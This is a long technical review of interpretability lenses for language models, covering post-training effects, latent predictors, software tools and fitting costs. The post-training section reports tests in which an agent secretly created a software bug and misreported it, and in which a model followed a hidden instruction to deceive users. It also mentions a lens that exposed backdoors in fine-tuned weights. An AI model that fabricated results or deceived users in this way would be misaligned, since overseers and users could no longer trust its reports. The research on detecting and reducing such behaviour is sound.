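These results show when the output becomes readable, but agreement could also rise for two other reasons. First, if the measure includes positions the model has already filled in, agreement will rise with each step even if the model gets no better at predicting the rest. Second, MDLM and SEDD adjust their final normalisation to the noise level. A plain logit lens leaves out this adjustment, so the researchers also tested a version that includes it.

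### Speech and images

Some speech models take in the user's audio and produce their own at the same time, often with text as an intermediate step. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to one of these models, PersonaPlex. While the user was speaking, the model output silence, but its middle layers decoded to words the user was about to say. For example, after the user said "pros", the lens gave "and", and after "and" it gave "cons".

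Chang and colleagues then measured how much probability the middle layers gave to the user's next piece of audio. When the user interrupted the model, this probability took 7 or 8 time steps (about 0.6 seconds) to recover. To shorten the delay, they added the average difference between listening and speaking states at the start of an interruption. The model's accuracy on questions that interrupted it rose from 28% to 45%. This suggests that the lens had correctly identified a delay in listening. It doesn't show that the decoded words themselves affected the model, because the added direction came from averaged states and not from the lens.

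These methods are harder to apply to images because a piece of an image usually has no next token to predict. In many models that combine images and text, the state at an image position affects the loss only through the text that follows. This may be why the tuned lens did no better than the logit lens on image positions in most of the models that *LatentLens* covered. The J-lens includes effects on later tokens, so in principle it should suit these positions better.

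*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language, vision and video models arrange their J-lens directions similarly, apart from a rotation. This similarity is in how concepts relate to one another, so a word decoded from an image may still not describe what the image shows.

### Networks with no vocabulary to decode into

Some networks predict in a learned latent space, so they have no vocabulary. For example, a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) takes in part of an image or video and predicts the vector that an encoder would produce for a hidden part. The loss measures the distance between the two vectors. TD-MPC2, the agent that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider studied, also predicts its own future internal states.

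Researchers can still calculate how an intermediate state affects the predicted vector, but that vector has no words attached. They can use a collection of labelled images in place of a vocabulary. The encoder turns each image into a vector, and the readout lists the images closest to the prediction. In the toy model, this would mean replacing the three token rows with vectors for photographs. The choice of photographs would limit what the readout could show, so if the collection had no trumpet, a trumpet state might come out as a horn. Researchers can also train a decoder to turn the vectors into words or pictures, but then, as with a probe, they have to rule out that the answer comes from the decoder itself.

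The theoretical argument is also weaker for latent predictors. Training a language model doesn't change which token comes next in the text, but training a latent predictor usually changes the encoder that produces its targets. If the encoder gave every image the same vector, the network could predict it perfectly without learning anything about the images. Developers try to prevent this collapse, but the encoder can still leave out details that are hard to predict. A low loss then shows only that the network tracks whatever the encoder retains.

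Methods that don't decode words should be easier to adapt. A susceptibility requires only a loss. A test for belief states requires a known source and the network's activations. The researcher would first have to work out which differences between futures the encoder preserves, because training would not require the network to distinguish two pasts that lead to different images but the same target vectors.

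## Models trained for more than the next token

Two models with the same architecture can need different lenses, because training determines what information their states contain. The argument so far for reading a model through its predictions depends on the model being trained to predict the next token of existing text. Deployed models also go through post-training, and some developers add losses on later tokens or on the model's own future states.

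### Reactions while the user is still writing

A pretrained model has to predict a user's question as well as the answer. A chat model no longer needs to predict what the user writes next, so its states on the user's text could instead help prepare the reply. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs of this by applying the J-lens in the same way to a production model and its base model.

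In one prompt, a user mentions taking some Tylenol and adds that all the pain is gone. These were among the top words in the lens at "is", before the user had asked for anything:

| Dose in the prompt | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 mg, a standard dose | pain, now, feels | safely, safe, maximum |
| 8000 mg, a dangerous overdose | pain, now, feels | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |

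The two models gave similar replies, but only the post-trained one seemed to assess the dose while reading the message. In nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" also ranked higher in the post-trained model during the user's message. The samples are small, but the Tylenol prompts are well controlled because they differ only in the dose.

Post-training also adds lens readings that conflict with what the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its answer with the option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, much more so than in the base model. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given.

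Researchers told a base model and a post-trained model not to think about a concept while copying a sentence. The concept usually appeared in the lens anyway, in both models. "Damn" also appeared in 82% of trials in the post-trained model, compared with 30% in the base model. It never appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively interpret the word as the model registering its failure, but they haven't shown that the failure, rather than the instruction alone, causes it to appear.

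### Using a base model's lens after post-training

Comparisons like these depend on which model the lens was fitted on. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) applied a J-lens fitted on the base version of Olmo 3 7B to checkpoints from three later stages of training: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

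The checkpoints processed written additions containing steps such as "8 + 1 (carry) = 9". Dalton multiplied each state by the base model's average Jacobian, then applied either the checkpoint's own output step or the base model's. The table gives the median rank of the carried digit just before it appears, over 30 cases:

| Checkpoint | With its own output step | With the base model's output step |
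|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,136 | 1.5 |
| Preference training | 33,643 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 49,591 | 2 |

The right-hand column shows that the digit was still in the model's states after post-training, and that the base lens and the later output steps no longer matched. The middle column alone could suggest that post-training had erased the digit. The mismatch affected some positions much more than others. Just before the result of the addition, both output steps gave median ranks between 1 and 2 for all three checkpoints.

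One solution is to refit the lens. The ready-made lens for Gemma came from the base model, so Ni and Zou fitted a new one on the instruction-tuned model for their main results. A base lens can still be useful. Petrowitsch and colleagues used one to decode the changes fine-tuning had made to the weights, and it often revealed the backdoor.

Dalton also trained probes for the carries, and these were about equally accurate after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. But replacing the relevant activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the expected answer in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning did make the written working more useful, as all three checkpoints answered more accurately when given the final checkpoint's working.

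### Changing behaviour by training an answer to a question nobody asks

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it behaves when uninterrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers took 10,000 tasks from training environments, let the model work on each, and stopped it at a random turn. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection using 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. They then removed the principles from the prompt and fine-tuned the model to produce the reflection, with no training loss on the task itself.

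The researchers tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one. In the other, the model played a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. Another model graded the answers from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The researchers also removed J-lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection that had become more prominent after training.

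| Test | Original model | Original, directions removed | Trained model | Trained, directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive role | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the directions undid most of the improvement and left the original model's score unchanged, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. The second test is less clear because removing the directions also made the original model more dishonest, by 0.10, compared with 0.18 for the trained model.

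The loss on a reflection can change the model's earlier states through attention, which is also how pre-caching arises. But the model uses the same weights at every position, so training may instead have made it more likely to represent honesty everywhere. Either explanation would support the idea that what a model is disposed to say affects how it acts.

### Separating storage from prediction

A transformer's state at "Davis" has to predict "plays" and also hold information for predicting later tokens, such as which instrument he plays. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) proposes that these two jobs compete, and that separating them should improve predictions.

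Their model has an extra slot after every token. The slot for "Davis" stores information for later, while the extra slot after it predicts "plays". Later tokens can read only the 64 most recent extra slots. The loss applies only to the extra slots, so the stored state isn't trained to make its own next-token prediction, although it still receives some gradient from the prediction in the slot beside it.

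An extra slot also gives the model more computation, so the researchers trained two other versions with extra slots but no separation. These are the results for models with 1.68 billion parameters:

| Design | Slot that predicts | Slots that distant later tokens can read | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The token's own | The token's own | 2.458 |
| Double memory | Extra | Both | 2.411 |
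| Delayed state | Extra | Extra | 2.410 |
| Separated | Extra | The token's own | 2.390 |

The separated design did best at all five sizes tested, starting at 53 million parameters. At the largest size, most of its advantage over the standard design also appears in the delayed-state model, which has the extra computation without the separation. As the models grew, the separated design's lead over the standard one widened from 0.042 to 0.068, but its lead over the delayed-state design stayed at about 0.02. Separation itself therefore seems to give a small benefit, with no sign that it grows with model size.

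The measured gradients fit the hypothesis. Compared with a standard model, the storage slots received relatively more gradient from later losses, and the prediction slots received less. Each training step takes up to twice as long, though the model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

With this design, the logit lens should work better on the prediction slots than on the storage slots, because nothing trains the storage slots to be in the output's coordinates. The J-lens might still work on the storage slots, since it includes effects on later tokens. Applying both lenses to both kinds of slot would test this.

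### Predicting the next state

A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so ordinary training doesn't require it to gather everything it knows about the past into one vector. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss that requires this. A small network, the dynamics model, receives the transformer's final-layer state at one token, along with the actual next token, and has to predict the final-layer state at that next token.

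They define a belief state as a sufficient statistic of the past, which means a summary *b* that predicts the whole future as well as the full text does:

*p*(all future tokens | *b*) = *p*(all future tokens | all tokens so far)

They prove that the final state must be a belief state if it gives exactly the correct next-token probabilities and if, together with the next token, it exactly determines the next state. Someone with only the current state could then predict a token, update the state, and repeat until the end of the text.

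With the source that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, a transformer could give "10" and "01" the same final state, because both lead to the same next-token prediction. But if a 0 follows, the next states have to differ, and the dynamics model can't produce two different states from the same input. The new loss therefore penalises giving "10" and "01" the same state.

A sufficient statistic need not be compact, however, since a vector that encoded the entire text would also satisfy the definition. The pressure to compress comes from the vector's limited size and the simplicity of the dynamics model, not from the theorem.

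In practice, the training loss has three parts:

total loss = next-token loss + *a* × error in the predicted state + *b* × KL divergence between the token predictions from the actual and predicted states

Here *a* and *b* are weights that the researchers choose. The last term trains only the dynamics model. The researchers can also apply the dynamics model several times in a row during training, which they call a longer horizon.

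They compared this method with ordinary training and with training to predict several tokens at once. One task was to continue taxi routes through Manhattan. Another was Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Test | Next token only | Several tokens | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid taxi routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes after random detours | 85% | 95% | 95% |
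| Effective dimensions of the taxi model's states | 160 | 58 | 53 |
| Countdown, horizon of 1 | 33% | 39% | 55% |
| Countdown, horizon of 8 | (same model) | 57% | 59% |

Predicting several tokens gave most of the benefits of predicting the next state on the taxi task, and on Countdown with a long horizon. Predicting the next state had a clearer advantage with a short horizon. In a test on children's stories, linear probes on the final states of the model trained this way also did best at predicting tokens up to 20 places ahead. Unlike the other methods that look ahead, this training did not make next-token predictions worse.

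The gains were smaller in language models with 1.3 billion parameters. Average accuracy on standard tests was 58.8% with ordinary training and either 58.8% or 59.2% with the new loss, depending on the horizon. The next-token loss rose by about 0.03. The more practical benefit was that generation became up to 3.3 times faster, because the dynamics model can draft several tokens for the transformer to check at once.

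Teoh and colleagues did not study how the states are arranged, so nobody knows whether they have the geometry that belief-state theory predicts. The dynamics model could serve as a readout, since running it forward from a state gives a possible continuation. But it can also solve problems that the transformer can't. When tracking rearrangements of five items, the transformer failed on sequences longer than the 12 tokens it had trained on. The dynamics model, starting from the transformer's first state, was more than 95% accurate on sequences of 36 tokens. Using it as a readout could therefore lead researchers to attribute the dynamics model's computation to the transformer.

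### Prediction heads as readouts

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict later tokens directly from the current state. In Meta's design, each distance has its own output head, and all the heads share the unembedding matrix. The heads are something like a built-in Future Lens. The training loss itself makes their predictions readable, as it does at the ends of Ouro's loops.

Separate heads can't show which tokens belong together. If a sentence is equally likely to continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", one head gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 0.5 each, and the next head gives "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each. Multiplying these probabilities gives "New Angeles" a probability of 0.25. DeepSeek-V3 avoids this by running its prediction modules in sequence. A head that contains a whole transformer layer has the same problem as the dynamics model, because it may compute the later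 token itself. A linear head would be easier to interpret.

Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026), in *LightMTP*, compared several of these designs in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Linear probes generally found more information about later tokens in the final layer than after ordinary training, but predictions of the next token usually got worse. (Ustaomeroglu and colleagues had found no consistent difference, but they measured how much a prompt's states reveal about later ones.)

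LightMTP adds a small head that predicts the model's future states at a layer two-thirds of the way up. It made later tokens easier to decode and harmed perplexity much less than Meta's main design did. Byte-level perplexity, where lower is better, was 1.683 for both ordinary training and one version of LightMTP, compared with 1.712 for Meta's design. However, the LightMTP head doesn't output words, so a researcher would need a lens for the target layer to read its predictions. Developers also usually discard such heads after training, and would have to keep them to use them as readouts.

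*Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses its extra predictions when it generates text. At chosen points, the model feeds its final state back in as input several times before writing the next token. Training matches each of these hidden steps to one of the upcoming tokens, so the usual output layer can decode it. The steps can attend to one another, which lets a later step correct an earlier one. In a Sudoku, for instance, a cell might allow 1 or 3 until the model determines that another cell in the row must be 3, which leaves only 1 for the first cell.

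Training extra tokens to look ahead raised accuracy on full-size Sudokus from 12.5% to 35.5%. Adding the same number of tokens without this training gave no improvement. On mazes, the gain over ordinary training was only three percentage points. The Sudoku result suggests that look-ahead training helps, but a decoded step could match an upcoming token without showing how the model chose it.

### Training for legibility

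Another approach is to build a model from parts that are easier to read. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) replaces most of the computation in each feedforward layer with pairs of detectors, A and B, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. One kind of unit computes A × B, which is high when both detectors are on. Another computes A × (1 − B), which is high when A is on and B is off. The vectors that attention moves between positions have the same form.

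A detector is easiest to read if its output *v* is usually close to 0 or 1, so Oskin penalised the average of *v*(1 − *v*). This made most feedforward detectors useless, for a reason that a short identity explains:

average of *v*(1 − *v*) = mean × (1 − mean) − variance

A detector that outputs 1 for half of all tokens and 0 for the rest has a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.25 and a penalty of zero. A detector that always outputs 0 also has a penalty of zero and is easier to learn. Oskin therefore added a second penalty for detectors whose variance falls below 0.003.

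Among feedforward detectors, the share that were both decisive and responsive to their input rose from 2% to 25%. It reached 78% when each unit could also learn how much of an ordinary activation function to mix in. For attention, the share was 50%. The second penalty also lowered perplexity from 23.2 to 20.1, and Oskin reports that the finished models matched a conventional one in quality.

Knowing when a unit is active doesn't show what it contributes. The logit lens gave a recognisable category for only 39% of the feedforward units, and adding a tuned lens raised this to 65%. For the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", the tuned lens decoded one middle-layer unit as "opposite", well before "worst" became the leading prediction.

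The legible model's predictions can sometimes be explained with far fewer components than a conventional model's. After "The cat is much bigger", a conventional model spread its prediction of "than" over about 1,200 components. The legible model used about 31, or 15 after Oskin also penalised detectors for being active at the same time. Several of the 15 responded to comparative words such as "longer" and "more". But other predictions still depended on hundreds of components, and abstract concepts in the deeper layers were still spread across many units.

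Editing the units worked better than naming them. In the deeper layers, changing a legible unit affected unrelated text far less than changing a conventional one. But units with readable labels under the logit lens tended to be worse places to edit, so a label was a poor guide to where an edit would work.

Oskin's models have only 125 million parameters, with one training run for each setting, so these results don't show that the method scales. Training also becomes unstable when more than about half of the feedforward units are pure set operations, which is why the best version keeps some of the ordinary activation function.

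## Software, fitted lenses and what they cost

Few researchers can train a model to suit their methods, so most work with models that developers have released. To apply a lens to such a model, they need its weights and software that exposes its activations. For the tuned lens and the J-lens, they also need a fitted matrix for each layer.

### From a prompt to an intervention

The first step is to load the model and record its residual stream while it runs on a prompt. TransformerLens, a free Python library that Neel Nanda created, does this in a few lines of code. *NNsight and NDIF* describes another library, NNsight, which also handles custom architectures. NNsight can run the same experiment on the user's own computer or on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service that hosts large open models.

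The rest of the logit lens is short. In pseudocode:

```
model  = load("gemma-3-4b")
states = run_and_record(model, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has")

for each layer:
    h = states[layer] at the last position
    scores = W_U · final_norm(h)
    print the highest-scoring tokens
```

This prompt comes from *J-Space* (2026), an article that compares the lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a model with 34 layers. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. The J-lens changes only one line:

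```
    scores = W_U · final_norm(J[layer] · h)
```

"Spiders" then appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

To test whether the model uses the word, the researcher can edit the state with a hook, which is a function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen layer. For a J-lens swap, the hook contains two lines:

```
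amounts = pseudoinverse(V) · h
h = h + V · (exchanged amounts − amounts)
```

*V* again holds the two words' J-lens vectors. These vectors usually aren't perpendicular, so a word's score differs from the amount of its vector in the state. The pseudoinverse finds the amounts. In the toy example, the state (1, 2) scores 4.5 for "trumpet" and 1 for "horn", but it consists of 2 units of the "trumpet" vector, (0.5, 2), and −4 units of the "horn" vector, (0, 0.5), so exchanging the scores would be a different edit from exchanging the amounts.

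### What it costs to fit a J-lens

Anthropic published its code for the J-lens as *jacobian-lens*. The calculation goes roughly like this:

```
J[layer] = 0 for every layer
for each prompt:
    run the model and keep the states at every layer
    for i = 1 to width:
        total = entry i of the final state, summed over positions
        gradients = backward(total)
        for each layer:
            row i of J[layer] += average of gradients[layer] over positions
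divide every J[layer] by the number of prompts
```

Each backward pass gives one row of the matrix for every layer. A state can't affect earlier positions, so its gradient covers only its own position and later ones, as the definition requires. The code sums over these positions, whereas the formula averages over them. If the prompts have equal lengths, this only multiplies the matrix by a constant, which the final normalisation removes.

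Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the number of entries in its residual-stream vector. Each prompt requires 4,096 backward passes, so ten prompts require about 41,000. Each layer's matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16.8 million. At two bytes an entry, that is about 34 MB per layer and 1.1 GB for all 32 layers.

The time depends on the size of the model as well as its width. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis, found that the number of operations on GPT-2 medium was close to

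operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens per prompt × width × prompts

This was about 8 × 10¹⁶ for 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens. Ten prompts of that length on the 8-billion-parameter model come to about the same number.

Other fitting times come from people using laptops. *The Jacobian lens* is part of an online course. Festyve published a lens for a DeepSeek coding model in *jspace-lenses*. *JLence* is an independent reproduction of Anthropic's experiments.

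| Model | Text | Hardware | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 100 prompts | One L4 GPU | 40 minutes | *Anthropic's J-Lens* |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100 prompts | Laptop | About 11 hours | *The Jacobian lens* |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 40 prompts | Apple M4 laptop | About 6 hours | Festyve |
| Gemma 2 9B | A small sample | Apple M3 Max | About 20 minutes | *JLence* |

The largest model has the shortest time because its lens averages over very little text, which leaves the early layers noisy.

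One user reported that 256,000 backward passes on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model took a few hours on a single H100, a data-centre GPU. That would be 50 prompts if the model was Qwen3.6-27B, which has a width of 5,120. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda writes that ten prompts seem to work well, which would cut the time to under an hour. At the same rate, ten prompts on the 8-billion-parameter model would take roughly ten minutes.

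The program can also estimate the matrix with less computation by backpropagating random mixtures of the final state's entries instead of computing every row. The combined results equal the true Jacobian on average. *jspace-lenses*, a different collection from Festyve's, includes a lens for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that appears to use 32 mixtures for each of 1,000 prompts. That makes 32,000 backward passes instead of 4.1 million, but each prompt's estimate is much noisier.

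A tuned lens takes up about as much space as a J-lens, but fitting it uses compute differently. Gradients don't have to pass through the model's layers, because each layer's lens connects directly to the output step, but every lens has to score the whole vocabulary at every position. For Llama 3.1 8B, with about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, a rough count gives 90 billion operations per training token. Fitting a J-lens on ten prompts therefore takes about as much compute as training a tuned lens on a million tokens, and fitting it on 1,000 prompts takes about as much as training on 100 million tokens. For comparison, the example in Tuned Lens' *Training and evaluating lenses* uses 16.4 million tokens just to evaluate a finished lens.

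Using a J-lens also takes computation. On the same model, decoding one layer into the full vocabulary adds about 7% to the computation for each token, nearly all of it from scoring the vocabulary. A monitor for specific words can store only their J-lens vectors and calculate one dot product for each. On GPT-2 medium, monitoring 1,000 words at five layers added less than 2%.

### The main tools

Many users don't have to fit a lens themselves. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, lets visitors read and swap J-lens concepts in a browser and download its lenses. *PatchLens* is a browser tool for people with no background in machine learning. The Tuned Lens library comes with some trained lenses and can train new ones.

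| Tool | Models | Maintenance | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Over 9,000 open models in more than 50 architecture families | Active; version 3.0 came out in April 2026 | Support for state-space models is experimental |
| NNsight | PyTorch models, including custom ones | Updated in May 2026 | Requires programming |
| NDIF | Open models up to Llama 3.1 405B | Updated in May 2026 | Users depend on a shared service |
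| Tuned Lens | Open transformers | Last packaged release in July 2023 | The interface may change without notice |
| *jacobian-lens* | Open decoder transformers | Anthropic doesn't maintain it | Its guide covers fitting and reading, not interventions |
| Neuronpedia's J-lens | 36 models soon after its July 2026 launch, up to Llama 70B | Adding models at launch | Needs a fitted lens for each model |
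| *PatchLens* | Models on NDIF | Research project from 2026 | Logit lens only, and one edit at a time |

Older versions of TransformerLens contained a rewritten copy of every architecture, so support for new models lagged. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, explains that the new version wraps the original Hugging Face code instead. At its release, the new loader couldn't yet spread a model across several GPUs through the library's own settings, and Larson had not yet tested it with quantised models, which store their weights at lower precision to save memory.

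NDIF's *NNsight* page offers free access keys and describes the hosted models as open for public use. But the *Remote Execution* documentation for lmprobe, another tool that relies on NDIF, says that only users in the United States have access. Users elsewhere may want to check before planning an experiment around NDIF.

In June 2026, the current packaged version of the tuned-lens library was still 0.2.0, which piwheels' *tuned-lens* page dates to July 2023. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, recorded a code change in August 2025, so the developers hadn't abandoned the library by then. The library can split a large model across GPUs or load its weights at 8-bit precision, but not both at once.

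*PatchLens* uses the plain logit lens because the other lenses would have to be fitted to each model it offers. A user can drag a state from one prompt into another and see whether the answer changes. In a study of 61 non-experts, 21 of the 32 who used *PatchLens* wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the architecture. The study was inconclusive about which group learned more.

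### Mistakes that change the result

Normalisation is easy to leave out, as in the simplified formula on Northeastern's course page, which goes straight from the state to the unembedding matrix. It is also easy to apply part of it twice. Older versions of TransformerLens multiplied the normalisation's learned gain into the unembedding matrix by default, so a lens that also applies the original normalisation uses the gain twice. The Tuned Lens tutorial turns that default off for this reason. Suppose the toy model rescales its state to (1, 1) and then applies gains of 2 and 1 to get (2, 1). Leaving out the gains makes "trumpet" and "horn" tie at 1, while applying them twice gives "trumpet" a score of 4.

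Implementation details also differ between model families. Gemma 2, for example, stores each normalisation gain as its difference from 1 and compresses the final logits so that none can exceed 30. To avoid errors, *JLence* calls the model's own normalisation code and checks that the lens reproduces the model's logits exactly at the last layer.

In many vocabularies, "Paris" and " Paris" with a leading space are different tokens, and so are "spider" and "spiders". A script that searches for only one form may rank a concept too low. A researcher who counts several forms of the target word should count as many forms of the control word. Spaces at the end of prompts also produced misleading results in a pilot of *PatchLens*, and two participants lost confidence in the tool.

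A user may also load a lens fitted to the wrong version of a model. Base and instruction-tuned versions usually have matrices of the same size, so the software can load either version's lens without an error. Dalton's experiments on written additions show that mixing parts from different training stages can make a digit seem to vanish. Users can check which model a lens belongs to, and how many prompts were used to fit it, in the *jspace-lenses* files.

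The number of prompts needed to fit a lens depends on the layer. Anthropic used 1,000 and suggests that about 100 is usable. On GPT-2 medium, the sampling error fell with the square root of the number of prompts, but it was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so matching layer 20's accuracy at layer 4 would take about 16 times as many prompts. Fitting early layers also makes each backward pass longer, so someone interested only in the middle of the network can save time by stopping the pass there. A simple check is to fit one lens on each half of the prompts and compare them, though two matching lenses can still share errors.

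Separate implementations can disagree too. Festyve compared a lens for the tiny Pythia-70M with Neuronpedia's and found similarities from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the layer. Numerical precision is one possible source of error. *JLence* checks its derivatives by nudging a state in both directions and measuring the difference in the output. On Gemma 2 9B, the error was about 0.5% with a step of 0.1, but 33% with a step of 0.001, because the difference became too small to measure accurately in 32-bit arithmetic.

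On small models, the raw average Jacobian may need adjusting. *Anthropic's J-Lens* added a multiple of the identity matrix to the Jacobian of GPT-2 medium, which improved its next-token readouts at every layer. This improvement alone is weak evidence that the Jacobian helps, because a large enough multiple turns the J-lens into the logit lens, which already did better than the unadjusted J-lens on this model. But at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275, so the Jacobian did improve the readout there, although the samples were small.

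When a monitor uses a short word list, applying a softmax to the scores can be misleading, because the probabilities sum to 1 even when no word on the list is relevant. If all the words concern violence, a question about the weather will still seem to involve one of them. Raw scores avoid this problem.

Interventions also need a control prompt. *JLence* swapped "France" for "China" in Gemma 2 9B, and the model's answer for France's capital changed from Paris to Beijing. The same edit also changed its answer for Germany, where Beijing reached a probability of 0.72. The swap had replaced something closer to "European country" than to "France", which prompts about France alone would not have shown. Neuronpedia found that swaps could easily be too strong in small models, where editing fewer layers worked better.

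### Why outsiders can't use these tools on closed models

Anthropic's published code works on open models such as Qwen, but outsiders can't use it to repeat the experiments on Claude unless Anthropic gives them access to the model's internals. A logit lens needs the intermediate states and the unembedding matrix, fitting a J-lens also needs gradients through the layers, and an intervention has to change a state while the model runs. The usual interface to a closed model returns only text, and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens.

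Outsiders wouldn't necessarily need a copy of the weights to study a closed model. NDIF's users already run experiments on models without having their own copies, and NDIF cites a 2023 proposal by Bucknall and Trager for "structured access", which would let outside researchers study closed models through controlled interfaces. A company could run the experiments on its own servers and send back only the results. It would have to limit what an experiment could return, because a program with unrestricted access could copy out the weights.
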